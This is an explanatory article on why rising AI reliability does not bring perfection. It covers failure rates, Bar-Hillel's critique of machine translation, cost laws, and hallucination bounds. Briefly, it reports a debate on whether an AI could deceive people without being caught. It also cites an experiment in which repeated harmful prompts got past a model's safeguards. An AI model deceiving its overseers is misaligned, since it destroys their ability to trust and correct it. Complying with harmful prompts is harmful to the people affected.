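# Near-perfect and perfect AI products: why rising reliability does not guarantee full reliability

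## What near-perfect and perfect mean, and why one need not lead to the other

Reliability is the degree to which a product does what people require of it. AI products such as chatbots, translation systems and driverless cars have become more reliable over the years, but this trend does not mean that they will some day stop failing. A product's failure rate can fall from 1% of cases this year to 0.1% next year, and keep falling for ever, without reaching zero. A product that has stopped failing can also look exactly the same, to everyone who uses or tests it, as one that still fails occasionally. Most of the concepts behind these points come from engineers who assess nuclear shutdown systems and aircraft controls, and the concepts apply to AI with little change.

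### Counting failures

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a requirement set for the product in advance. If requirements could be set afterwards, a developer could always decide that a bad output was never part of the job. The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a task. For products that answer one request at a time, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that the product fails on one randomly chosen request. Engineers also express reliability in *nines*. 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

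Take a product that handles a million requests a day.

| Reliability | Probability of failure on demand | Failures a day | Average gap between failures | One user's chance of a year without failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9 seconds | practically none |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 2.6% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 14 minutes | 69% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | no failures | 100% |

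The last column is for a person who makes ten requests a day, or 3,650 a year. If each request fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ requests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For any $p$ above zero, this chance approaches zero as $n$ grows, while at $p = 0$ it stays at 1. Going from four nines to perfect is therefore different in kind from going from three nines to four, because every near-perfect product fails with enough use.

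*Exposure is* the total amount of use, in tasks, hours or miles, over which failures can occur. If a developer improves a product from 99.9% to 99.99% reliability while its use grows from one million to ten million requests a day, the product still fails 1,000 times a day.

The chance that a product fails on a randomly chosen request also depends on its *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose the product fails on 1 in 20,000 ordinary requests and on 1 in 200 requests that involve handwriting. If handwriting makes up 1% of the traffic, the product fails about 100 times a day, which is four nines. If a hospital chain signs up and handwriting rises to 20%, the product fails about 1,040 times a day, which is about three nines, even though its code hasn't changed.

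### Perfection, as distinct from correctness

Bev Littlewood, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the institute SRI International, define perfection in a way that suits this subject. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), they call a component perfect if it "will not fail however much operational exposure it receives". They count only critical failures. Regulators may define what counts as critical (for an aircraft, "inability to continue safe flight and landing"), or the definition may come from the top-level claims of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

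Littlewood and Rushby chose the word "perfection", knowing that it has many unwanted connotations, because engineers judge "correctness" against requirements that are often long, detailed and wrong. A shutdown system that formats its log entries badly is incorrect, but it may still be perfect because the bad formatting never causes a critical failure. Software can also satisfy every requirement and still fail critically because whoever wrote the requirements left out a critical case. Littlewood and Rushby judge perfection against the critical properties as they should have been written, and treat the chance that someone wrote them down wrongly as another source of uncertainty.

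The motivating case was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and uses no software. An engineer might seriously claim that its design contains no faults, and a sceptical regulator might accept that claim with high confidence, though not certainty.

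This gives two numbers that are easy to mix up. One is the probability of failure on demand. The other is the *probability of perfection*, an assessor's degree of belief that the product is perfect. Compare a system that fails on 1% of demands with a system that an assessor is 99% sure is perfect. Over a million demands the first will fail about 10,000 times. The other will, with 99% probability, not fail once, and with 1% probability it will fail at some rate that nobody knows. (Littlewood and Rushby also worked out how to combine the two kinds of number when a system has one component of each kind.)

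Whether perfection is possible depends on the requirement. No chatbot can be expected to meet the requirement "never give a false answer." But it might be possible to guarantee that a chatbot never sends a payment the user has not confirmed, since a few lines of ordinary code between the chatbot and the bank could enforce that rule.

### The argument

With these terms the argument is short.

1. A product is perfect only if its failure rate in the stated environment is exactly zero and stays there.
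2. A record of rising reliability shows that the failure rate has fallen, and gives some reason to expect it to fall further.
3. A quantity that keeps falling need not reach zero. If it does reach zero, a finite record of use cannot tell zero from a small enough positive number. And the figure holds only for the conditions in which the product was in use at the time.
4. So rising reliability, at however many nines, does not establish that the product will become perfect, or that anyone could show that it had.

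Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 2 is a generous assumption in the optimist's favor. A critic should focus on premise 3, which combines four separate ways to fall short. The million-request product, which now fails 100 times a day, can illustrate all four.

A product's reliability may level off. Suppose a product fails 100 times a day, and 20 of those failures come from mistakes in users' uploaded documents that it cannot detect. If each new release halves the other 80, the daily count runs 100, 60, 40, 30, 25, and never falls below 20.

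Even if the failure rate has no floor above zero, the product may never become perfect. If each release halves *all* the failures at the same cost, then after ten releases the product fails about once in ten days, and after twenty about once in 29 years. With enough releases, the rate drops below any figure above zero. But any budget pays for only a finite number of halvings, so the rate never reaches zero.

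Endless halving is an idealisation. A program may contain a finite number of faults, and a developer may one day remove the last of them. The product would then be perfect, but this would be hard to show. Suppose the last fault would have caused one failure in 100 million requests, or one every hundred days on average. A week without failures after the repair would be little evidence that the fault was gone, because the same week would almost certainly have passed without failures even if the fault had remained.

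Finally, a product can become perfect, and someone can even prove it, but then the conditions of use can change. For example, users may begin to upload a new file format, or another team may connect the product to a booking system. The proof covered only the earlier conditions, so it doesn't show that the product is still perfect.

These four cases need different remedies. More of the same kind of repair helps only with endless halving. A floor requires better information or a narrower job, and missing proof requires a different kind of evidence. Changing conditions require limits on where people may use the product.

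The argument allows for perfect products. A function that adds two eight-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a laptop can check them all in less than a second. Imperfect products can also be useful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. They wrote that perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard for systems that learn statistically, but that it isn't the goal in fraud detection or weather forecasting, where a system is useful as soon as it beats the existing method. They saw the problem in consumer products, where people expect AI to be deterministic, like software. Ordinary software has plenty of faults too, but it tends to fail in the same way on the same input, so its users can learn to avoid the inputs that cause failures.

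### Bar-Hillel on machine translation

An early application of this reasoning to an AI product, perhaps the first, concerned translation. In the autumn of 1958 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, visited almost all the major American research centres for machine translation. He estimated that the field had grown from the equivalent of about three full-time researchers in 1952 to between 200 and 250. Many groups were aiming for what he called fully automatic high quality translation, and one at Georgetown University claimed that this was within reach for Russian to English.

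Bar-Hillel (1960) argued in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that optimists about machine translation had misread their own progress. They had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were "very hard indeed".

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel's appendix to the survey, illustrates the difference with arithmetic. A Russian sentence of twenty words may have tens of thousands of possible renderings, since many of its words have several English equivalents. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three candidates each, or $3^4 = 81$ renderings. If there were, say, 40,000 to begin with, the program has eliminated 99.8% of them, and the job looks almost finished.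 But the reader needs one rendering, and the four words are still open because the easy methods did not work on them. Bar-Hillel used a borrowed name, the "80% fallacy", for the mistake of thinking such a job is almost finished. He wrote that the remaining 20% would take many times the effort of the first 80%, and that no conceivable effort would achieve the last few percent.

Bar-Hillel argued for the floor with a short example. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could.

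The obvious reply was that the program should look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had suggested that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel answered that this holds for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that is not in the text. Here they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Neighbouring words alone can't replace that knowledge. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, but "pen" means the writing tool only in the first.

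His colleagues then proposed giving the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this a demand for a "universal encyclopedia" and dismissed it as "utterly chimerical". He said people know indefinitely many facts because they infer them on the spot. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven, without having stored these further facts. He knew of no serious proposal for making a machine infer this way.

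He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought that as long as they occur sometimes, anyone who promises translation as good as a qualified translator's has to employ a human post-editor to correct the machine's output. Later arguments about rare failures share this reasoning. Even when failures are very rare, someone still has to check the output, because nobody knows beforehand which page contains the bad sentence.

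Bar-Hillel was harsher about a compromise that many groups favoured, which was to settle for output that read smoothly and was right most of the time, since they could not make it always right. The trade's slogan was "95%", which he did not take literally. A program could reach that level by printing the most common translation of every ambiguous word, or by applying rules that usually hold. He thought the result would be low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being right, a letter of twenty sentences has only a 36% chance of containing no mistake, and the reader cannot tell from the smooth grammar where any mistakes are.

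He wanted the opposite compromise. Where the program could not settle a word, it should print the alternatives, or an ungrammatical line, and leave the choice to the post-editor. Where it did print a single grammatical sentence, that sentence should be "failsafe", a term he took from a research group at Harvard. The output would be less smooth, but the post-editor could trust the sentences that were smooth. This works only if the program can tell which ambiguities it has settled. That was a fairly natural assumption for the rule-based programs of 1960, because their rules left either one candidate or several. A modern system learns from examples and has no such list of candidates, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Any marker of doubt it prints is therefore only as reliable as its estimate of its own uncertainty.

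Bar-Hillel wrote that by "100%" he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and not "some heavenly ideal of perfection". He was therefore predicting that machine translation would fall short of ordinary human quality, and his argument should be judged today by that standard. This is a much bolder claim than saying machine translation will never be perfect, and evidence can refute it.

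### What became of his predictions

The best evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where human annotators compare translation systems on fresh texts every year. WMT often includes a human translation in the comparison. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the campaigns in which annotators had marked and classified every error. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In 2025 WMT deliberately picked harder texts, and *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, beat the other systems in 14 of the 15.

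Tom Kocmi, who led that work, told the podcast of Slator, a news outlet for the language industry, that claims of human parity are unreliable. He pointed out that WMT's translators were tired, short of time and not allowed to correct machine output. This is a good reason to doubt that machines surpass the best translators. It gives less reason to doubt that they match the average translator, which was Bar-Hillel's standard, because a professional in a hurry is probably not far from average.

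So his boldest claim has failed, at least for widely spoken languages. The universal encyclopedia was not chimerical in the sense he needed, because language models pick up a usable stock of facts about boxes and playpens from enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing the facts down. (WMT's new texts are a better test of this than the pen sentence, which is so famous that a current model's getting it right proves little.) Coverage is uneven, however. In 2025 the best system from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5 points out of 100, while the best from English into Czech scored 90.1. The annotators for Maasai agreed with one another only weakly, so that figure is rough, but no plausible correction would bring it near the Czech score.

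A machine can beat the average translator and still be far from perfect, because human translations contain many errors. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had thirteen professional linguists re-examine English-to-Russian translations from 2024 without time pressure. Each serious error counted for five penalty points and each minor error for one. The human translation averaged 9.38 points a segment and the best machine translation 8.21, both far above the zero that an error-free translation would score.

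The same experiment supports Bar-Hillel's warning that smooth machine text can hide its errors. WMT's own annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment and found 0.65 errors per segment. The linguists spent more than six minutes and found 4.66. Part of the gap comes from a finer scale, which let the linguists record very slight flaws. But a separate group, who used WMT's own protocol and took about two and a half minutes, found 3.34. Hurried readers seem to miss most errors in a good translation, even when their job is to find them. Bar-Hillel pictured machine text as smooth and inaccurate, whereas Popov and colleagues conclude that the top systems may now be more accurate than the human translator and less fluent.

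*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) examined 5,000 real-world outputs of Tencent's previous translation model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. It notes that readers can rarely detect such errors from how fluent the text is. Language models assessed the outputs, so the exact share is uncertain. The new model cuts the share of outputs with mistranslations by 43%, which is a large improvement for one generation, but the share is still more than half of what it was.

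Automatic checkers can also miss errors in fluent text. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate the documents of WMT's 2026 campaign and used quality metrics to pick the best version of each. About 145 of the 3,277 picks were in the wrong language. These included 54 of the 198 picks for Kazakh, and nearly all of those 54 were in fluent Russian. When Kim and colleagues replaced people's names in a reference translation with other names, the two most robust metrics scored the falsified reference as a better match for a system's output than the original in about a quarter of cases.

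Bar-Hillel's remark about the hard remainder has also held up, though the remainder now consists of different problems. The top system for a language pair often fails to score above 90, even though for most passages at least one system does. From English into Estonian, the best system scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech, where the automatic transcript probably contained errors. Kocmi and colleagues list non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender among the remaining weak points. Because WMT selected many of these texts for their difficulty, the scores show where systems fail but are a poor guide to how often they would fail under an ordinary operational profile.

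His practical advice, to pair the machine with a human post-editor, has held up best. For its 2026 campaign, WMT (2026) lifted the old ban on starting from machine output and encouraged its translators to do so, while many language pairs got no human reference. An automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave the post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3, ahead of every machine, and human translation from scratch 13.3. The judge may favour text that stays close to the structure of the source, as post-edited text tends to, so this is weak evidence until human ratings confirm it. The failsafe half of his advice has had less success, since systems in these campaigns produce one finished text per document without marking the doubtful words.

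In describing the 80% fallacy, he placed a few percent beyond every conceivable effort. Machines now handle the kind of sentences he had in mind, but it is still unknown whether some other few percent will stay out of reach. WMT scores provide no evidence for or against his separate claim that the last part takes many times the effort of the first, because the annotators score translations, not the work of producing them.

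## How much effort each further cut in the failure rate takes

Bar-Hillel's claim that the last part of a job takes many times the effort of the first is about how quickly failures fall as effort rises. Effort can mean computing power, training data, engineers' time or money. Failures fall at very different rates under two simple laws, and much of the disagreement about how reliable AI will become is about which law applies.

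### Two cost laws

Under the *logarithmic law*, reducing the failure probability to $d$ takes effort proportional to $\log(1/d)$, so each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort. Randomised algorithms, which make some of their choices by chance, behave like this. Suppose such an algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. If an engineer runs it $k$ times with fresh random choices and takes the majority answer, the chance that this answer is wrong is at most $e^{-k/18}$. About 41 runs are enough for 90% reliability, 83 for 99% and 124 for 99.9%. Error-correcting codes add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage from noise. Their chance of a wrong decoding also falls exponentially as the coded blocks get longer, provided the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity.

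Under the *power law*, the failure probability is proportional to total effort to the power $-a$, so each additional nine multiplies the total effort by $10^{1/a}$. The table shows the total effort for each level of reliability if the first nine takes one unit of effort.

| Reliability | Logarithmic law | Power law, $a = 0.5$ | Power law, $a = 0.25$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
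| 99% | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Under either law, no finite amount of effort reduces the failure rate to zero. But under the logarithmic law, a developer can feasibly reach so many nines that the remaining failures may hardly matter. Under the power law with $a = 0.25$, the developer will probably have to stop at two nines.

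### Barak and Karnofsky

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that neural networks, unlike randomised algorithms, follow the power law, because in every scaling law he knew of, their error fell as a power of computation, with an exponent below one. He therefore expected AI to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before it reached 99.9% reliability on the tasks it was already doing. He was commenting on *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The two were discussing whether an AI system could deceive people reliably enough never to get caught, which Barak doubted because AI systems weren't very reliable at anything else.

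Karnofsky replied that people are unreliable too, but get reliable results by putting more effort into the steps that matter, consulting one another and setting up procedures that catch mistakes. An AI system that could tell which of its own thoughts were unreliable might do the same, and become very reliable overall even if its baseline reliability was poor. (Engineers call the procedures and tools around a model its *scaffolding*.) Barak agreed that systems would likely come to vary their effort, and pointed out that ChatGPT at the time put the same effort into a joke as into medical advice. But he knew of no way to achieve the logarithmic rate with extra computation at answering time. Karnofsky was not convinced that the amount of extra computation had to be large.

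The randomised algorithm is right with probability 2/3 on *every* input. A neural network that is right two-thirds of the time on average may always be right on two-thirds of the inputs and always wrong on the rest, in which case running it a thousand times would not reduce its failure rate. Karnofsky's procedures avoid this problem only if the checks don't share the mistakes of the system they check, which experiments on voting and review can test.

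Barak's evidence also has a gap. The best-known scaling law, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its model Chinchilla, splits a language model's prediction error into three terms. One is constant, one falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.34, and one falls as the amount of training text to the power −0.28. Cutting both falling terms tenfold takes about 870 times the parameters and 3,700 times the text. Training computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises about three million times. But prediction error measures how low a probability the model assigned to each actual next word, and a product's failure rate on a task can fall much faster or more slowly than that. The law is good evidence that scaling alone has steeply diminishing returns, but we can't use it to calculate how many nines of reliability a product will reach.

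### Computation at the time of answering

Developers can also use more computation after training, by letting a model make several attempts or reason for longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the logarithmic law can turn into the power law here. They used data on small language models that attempted 128 mathematics problems many times, and on repeated attempts to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. An item counted as a success if any attempt worked. The failure rate on each item fell exponentially with the number of attempts, in line with the logarithmic law, but the average failure rate across all items in a set usually fell only as a power law.

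The reason is that a few items are far harder than the others. Suppose the problems in a benchmark have single-attempt success rates $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. After $k$ attempts the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

It takes 9 attempts to get the average failure rate down to 10%, 99 to reach 1% and 999 to reach 0.1%. Each tenfold cut takes about ten times as many attempts as the last, although the failure rate on any single problem doesn't follow this pattern. The easy problems are solved early, and the remaining failures come from the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ exactly when the density of problems near $p = 0$ behaves like $p^{b-1}$. The more problems there are that the model can barely do, the smaller $b$ is and the more attempts each tenfold cut takes.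 For attacks on Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell faster than any power law. This fits the theory, because every harmful prompt got past the model's safeguards within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts.

This settles much of the dispute. On any one task that a model sometimes gets right, the effort needed can grow only logarithmically as the failure rate falls. But a product's failure rate is an average over its operational profile, and that average tends to follow the power law.

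Even the power law is a best case, because these experiments count a success if any attempt is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives the exponential fall only for the case where samples are independent and an oracle picks out the correct one. An attacker can see when an attack has worked, and a proof checker can confirm a proof, but a patient who gets ten different drug doses from a chatbot doesn't know which to take.

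Researchers have not agreed on one law for this kind of computation. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) found none that covered all the methods, partly because results depend on how hard the tasks are and how accurate the feedback is. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula with a power-law term in the number of samples. Longer reasoning is harder to model than repeated sampling. If each extra block of reasoning had the same independent chance of success, failures would fall exponentially, but *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) warns that this assumption may predict poorly, because an unfinished attempt may already contain a workable strategy and need only more time to complete the proof.

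### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, popularised a more hopeful view of how much effort each further cut in the failure rate takes. In an October 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called developing self-driving cars a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled that a practically perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 had made him think the product was very close.

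The phrase describes the logarithmic law, in which each nine takes equal work. This is the more favourable of the two laws. After four nines, the fifth takes a quarter as much work as the developer has already done. People often quote the phrase as a pessimistic one, and Karpathy did use it to explain why products take so long.

Some retellings of the equal-work rule make each nine much harder to gain. The Technium's *The March of Nines*, by Kevin Kelly, reports the rule as workplace folklore, along with a rival rule that each nine takes ten times the effort of the last. It then estimates that Waymo has spent $25 billion so far and will have to spend about as much again to reach full autonomy. Equal work per nine gives that result only if Waymo has as many nines still to gain as it has gained already. If each nine takes as much work as all the earlier ones combined, the total work doubles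 with each nine. That is a power law with $a \approx 3.3$, and effort still grows far more slowly under it than under the exponents in the table.

There is little evidence that each nine takes equal work. Karpathy drew on his experience at Tesla, where he thought the team had got through two or three nines in about five years, though he wasn't sure of the number. That comes to 20 to 30 months per nine, but this measures time, not effort. If the team's computers, data and budget grew several-fold over the period, a steady pace would fit a power law just as well.

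Kelly attributes the rising effort to developers having to find a new method for each further nine, because doing more of the same won't reach it. This is plausible, and it limits how well any measured exponent can predict future progress, since a scaling law describes one method. Patel suggested to Karpathy that current models already have much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build. Karpathy was unsure how much of it they have, because the models still have many gaps.

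### Cheaper computation

The effort that a power law requires is easier to afford if it keeps getting cheaper, as it has for AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and finds that it fell 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

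At a growth rate of 13-fold a year, a fixed budget buys 100 times as much after about 1.8 years, since $13^{1.8} \approx 100$. That would add one more nine every 1.8 years if $a = 0.5$, or every 3.6 years if $a = 0.25$.

This is only an illustration. Roodman and Bye measured the price of reaching the *same* score, so their result doesn't show that spending the savings would raise the score. The illustration assumes that it would add nines at $a = 0.5$, and the exponent for a real product could be quite different. The price also falls more slowly as a level of performance gets older, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower pace, a 100-fold fall takes about three years.

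Other estimates are less favorable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from 21,024 posted prices. The index roughly halved each year, and at that rate a 100-fold fall takes more than six years. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used grew faster than the price of text fell. This last measure is probably the most relevant for developers who pay for longer reasoning to improve reliability.

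### Failures that more effort does not remove

Both laws assume that enough effort can remove any failure. Often some failures remain, and the failure rate is better described by

$$d = d_0 + C \cdot \text{effort}^{-a},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $d_0$ is the *irreducible error*. Take a product that fails on 1% of requests, half of them irreducible. With $a = 0.5$, 100 times the effort cuts the other half tenfold, but the total falls only from 1% to 0.55%.

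Ambiguous questions are one source of such a floor. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Suppose 1% of requests have two possible readings, and 60% of the users who send them mean the more common one. A product that always answers the more common reading fails on 0.4% of all requests, and no product can do better if it sees only the same words and answers without first asking what the user meant.

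Missing information has the same effect. Trigram models, an old type of language model, predicted each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model predicts the next word from "out of" alone. If the two sentences are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her" and "his" half the time, however much text its developers train it on.

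Wrong labels in a test keep even a perfect product's measured error above zero. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect product will score 98%, and a product that scores higher must have reproduced some of the mistakes. Wrong statements in training text do more harm, because models learn to repeat them.

These floors are fixed only if the task and the available information stay the same. The product can ask which kind of phone the user means, and a model that reads the whole sentence has no trouble with "her mind". A floor may also apply to one model but not another. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered either 2 or 3. Language models take in text as chunks of several letters, which makes it harder to count individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and reliably finds the one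 D.

### Why language models hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues also derived a floor for the rate of *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. It applies to *base models*, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large body of text. The floor exists even if every statement in that text is true.

Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones, which is usually much larger: a person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Now set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. Use the language model as the judge, by accepting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items that this judge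 gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the probability $\text{err}$ that the model generates a false statement satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text.

Both kinds of mistake by the judge lead to generated falsehoods. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a noticeable probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model has given a true statement too little probability. A calibrated model must still give the rejected statements, taken together, as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones among them can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones. Ordinary training keeps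 $\delta$ small because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training error just by rescaling its probabilities.

The judge does worst on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. For these, the floor depends on how many facts occur only once in training. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. This rests on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of a sample that consists of things seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next draw is new. The exact theorem subtracts $\delta$ and other corrections, which total about one percentage point for a billion training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model can get close to this floor. More text lowers the floor only if it repeats known facts more than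 it introduces new people.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that in the original version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source documents can contain. A true statement that Wikipedia lacks would therefore count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 version can count only real falsehoods as hallucinations, but it assumes the training text has no errors, and the errors in real text would normally make hallucination worse.

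Not every AI product must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program is badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$, since it does not imitate the distribution of real text. Later stages of training can also move a language model away from that distribution.

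Language models often guess when they are unsure, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. When they told DeepSeek-V3 to state Kalai's birthday only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ if it answers and does better to abstain.

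Abstaining turns wrong answers into missing ones. Whether that reduces failures depends on whether the requirement counts a missing answer as a failure. A product that always abstains never states a false birthday, but it doesn't help a user who needs the date. Abstaining at the right times also requires accurate confidence estimates. If a model's estimates are accurate and it answers only when they are above 90%, up to one answer in ten may still be wrong. To guarantee that 99.9% of its answers are correct, it would need a threshold of 99.9% and estimates that are accurate at that level.

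## Why rare failures outlast finding and fixing

Most products become more reliable through a repair cycle. People use the product, it fails, and a developer finds and repairs the cause. Engineers call the cause a *fault*, which is a defect, such as a wrong line of code, that produces a failure whenever some input triggers it. If every repair removes a fault and adds none, the cycle should end with no faults left.

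But the cycle first removes the faults that cause the most frequent failures. A fault that causes a failure every day will probably show up in the first week, while one that causes a failure every thousand years will probably stay hidden for the product's whole life. Each later repair therefore takes longer to reach and improves the product less.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from a military-style command and control system. By its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and they estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. This is close to the power law with $a = 0.5$, and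 at the same pace, adding one more nine would take about 80 times as much total testing. These estimates come from a model fitted to one program, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

### A ceiling on what repair leaves behind

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield worked out how unreliable a program can still be after a given amount of use and repair, using only an estimate of how many faults it had at the start.

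Take a single fault that causes failures at rate $r$ per hour. The chance that it causes no failure in $t$ hours, and so escapes repair, is $e^{-rt}$. If it escapes, it goes on causing failures at rate $r$. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after $t$ hours is therefore

$$r\,e^{-rt}.$$

This contribution is small when $r$ is large, because developers have almost certainly repaired the fault, and when $r$ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. Its derivative with respect to $r$ is $e^{-rt}(1 - rt)$, which is zero at $r = 1/t$. The contribution is largest there, so a fault contributes at most $1/(et)$ on average, whatever its rate, where $e \approx 2.718$. The table shows four faults after a million hours of use.

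| Fault causes one failure in | Chance it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 0.01 |

If the program started with $N$ faults, its expected failure rate after $t$ hours is at most

$$\frac{N}{et}.$$

With 100 faults and a million hours, the ceiling is $100/(2.718 \times 10^6)$, or about 3.7 failures in 100,000 hours. Lowering it to one failure in a billion hours, a common requirement for critical aircraft systems, would take about 37 billion hours.

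The number of faults must be estimated separately, usually from the length of the code. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) reports that he and three colleagues consider under one fault per thousand delivered lines good practice. He knew of no better results than those of the company Praxis, which achieved 0.04 faults per thousand lines on a 100,000-line smart card project. A program of that length would start with up to 100 faults under good practice and about four at Praxis's rate. After a million hours of use and repair, the ceiling on its failure rate would be 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours under good practice and 0.15 at Praxis's rate. Avoiding those faults while writing the program therefore lowers the ceiling by the same amount as using and repairing it for 25 times as long.

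The derivation relies on four assumptions, which Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out:

1. Repairing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures.
2. Each fault's rate stays constant, which requires a stable operational profile.
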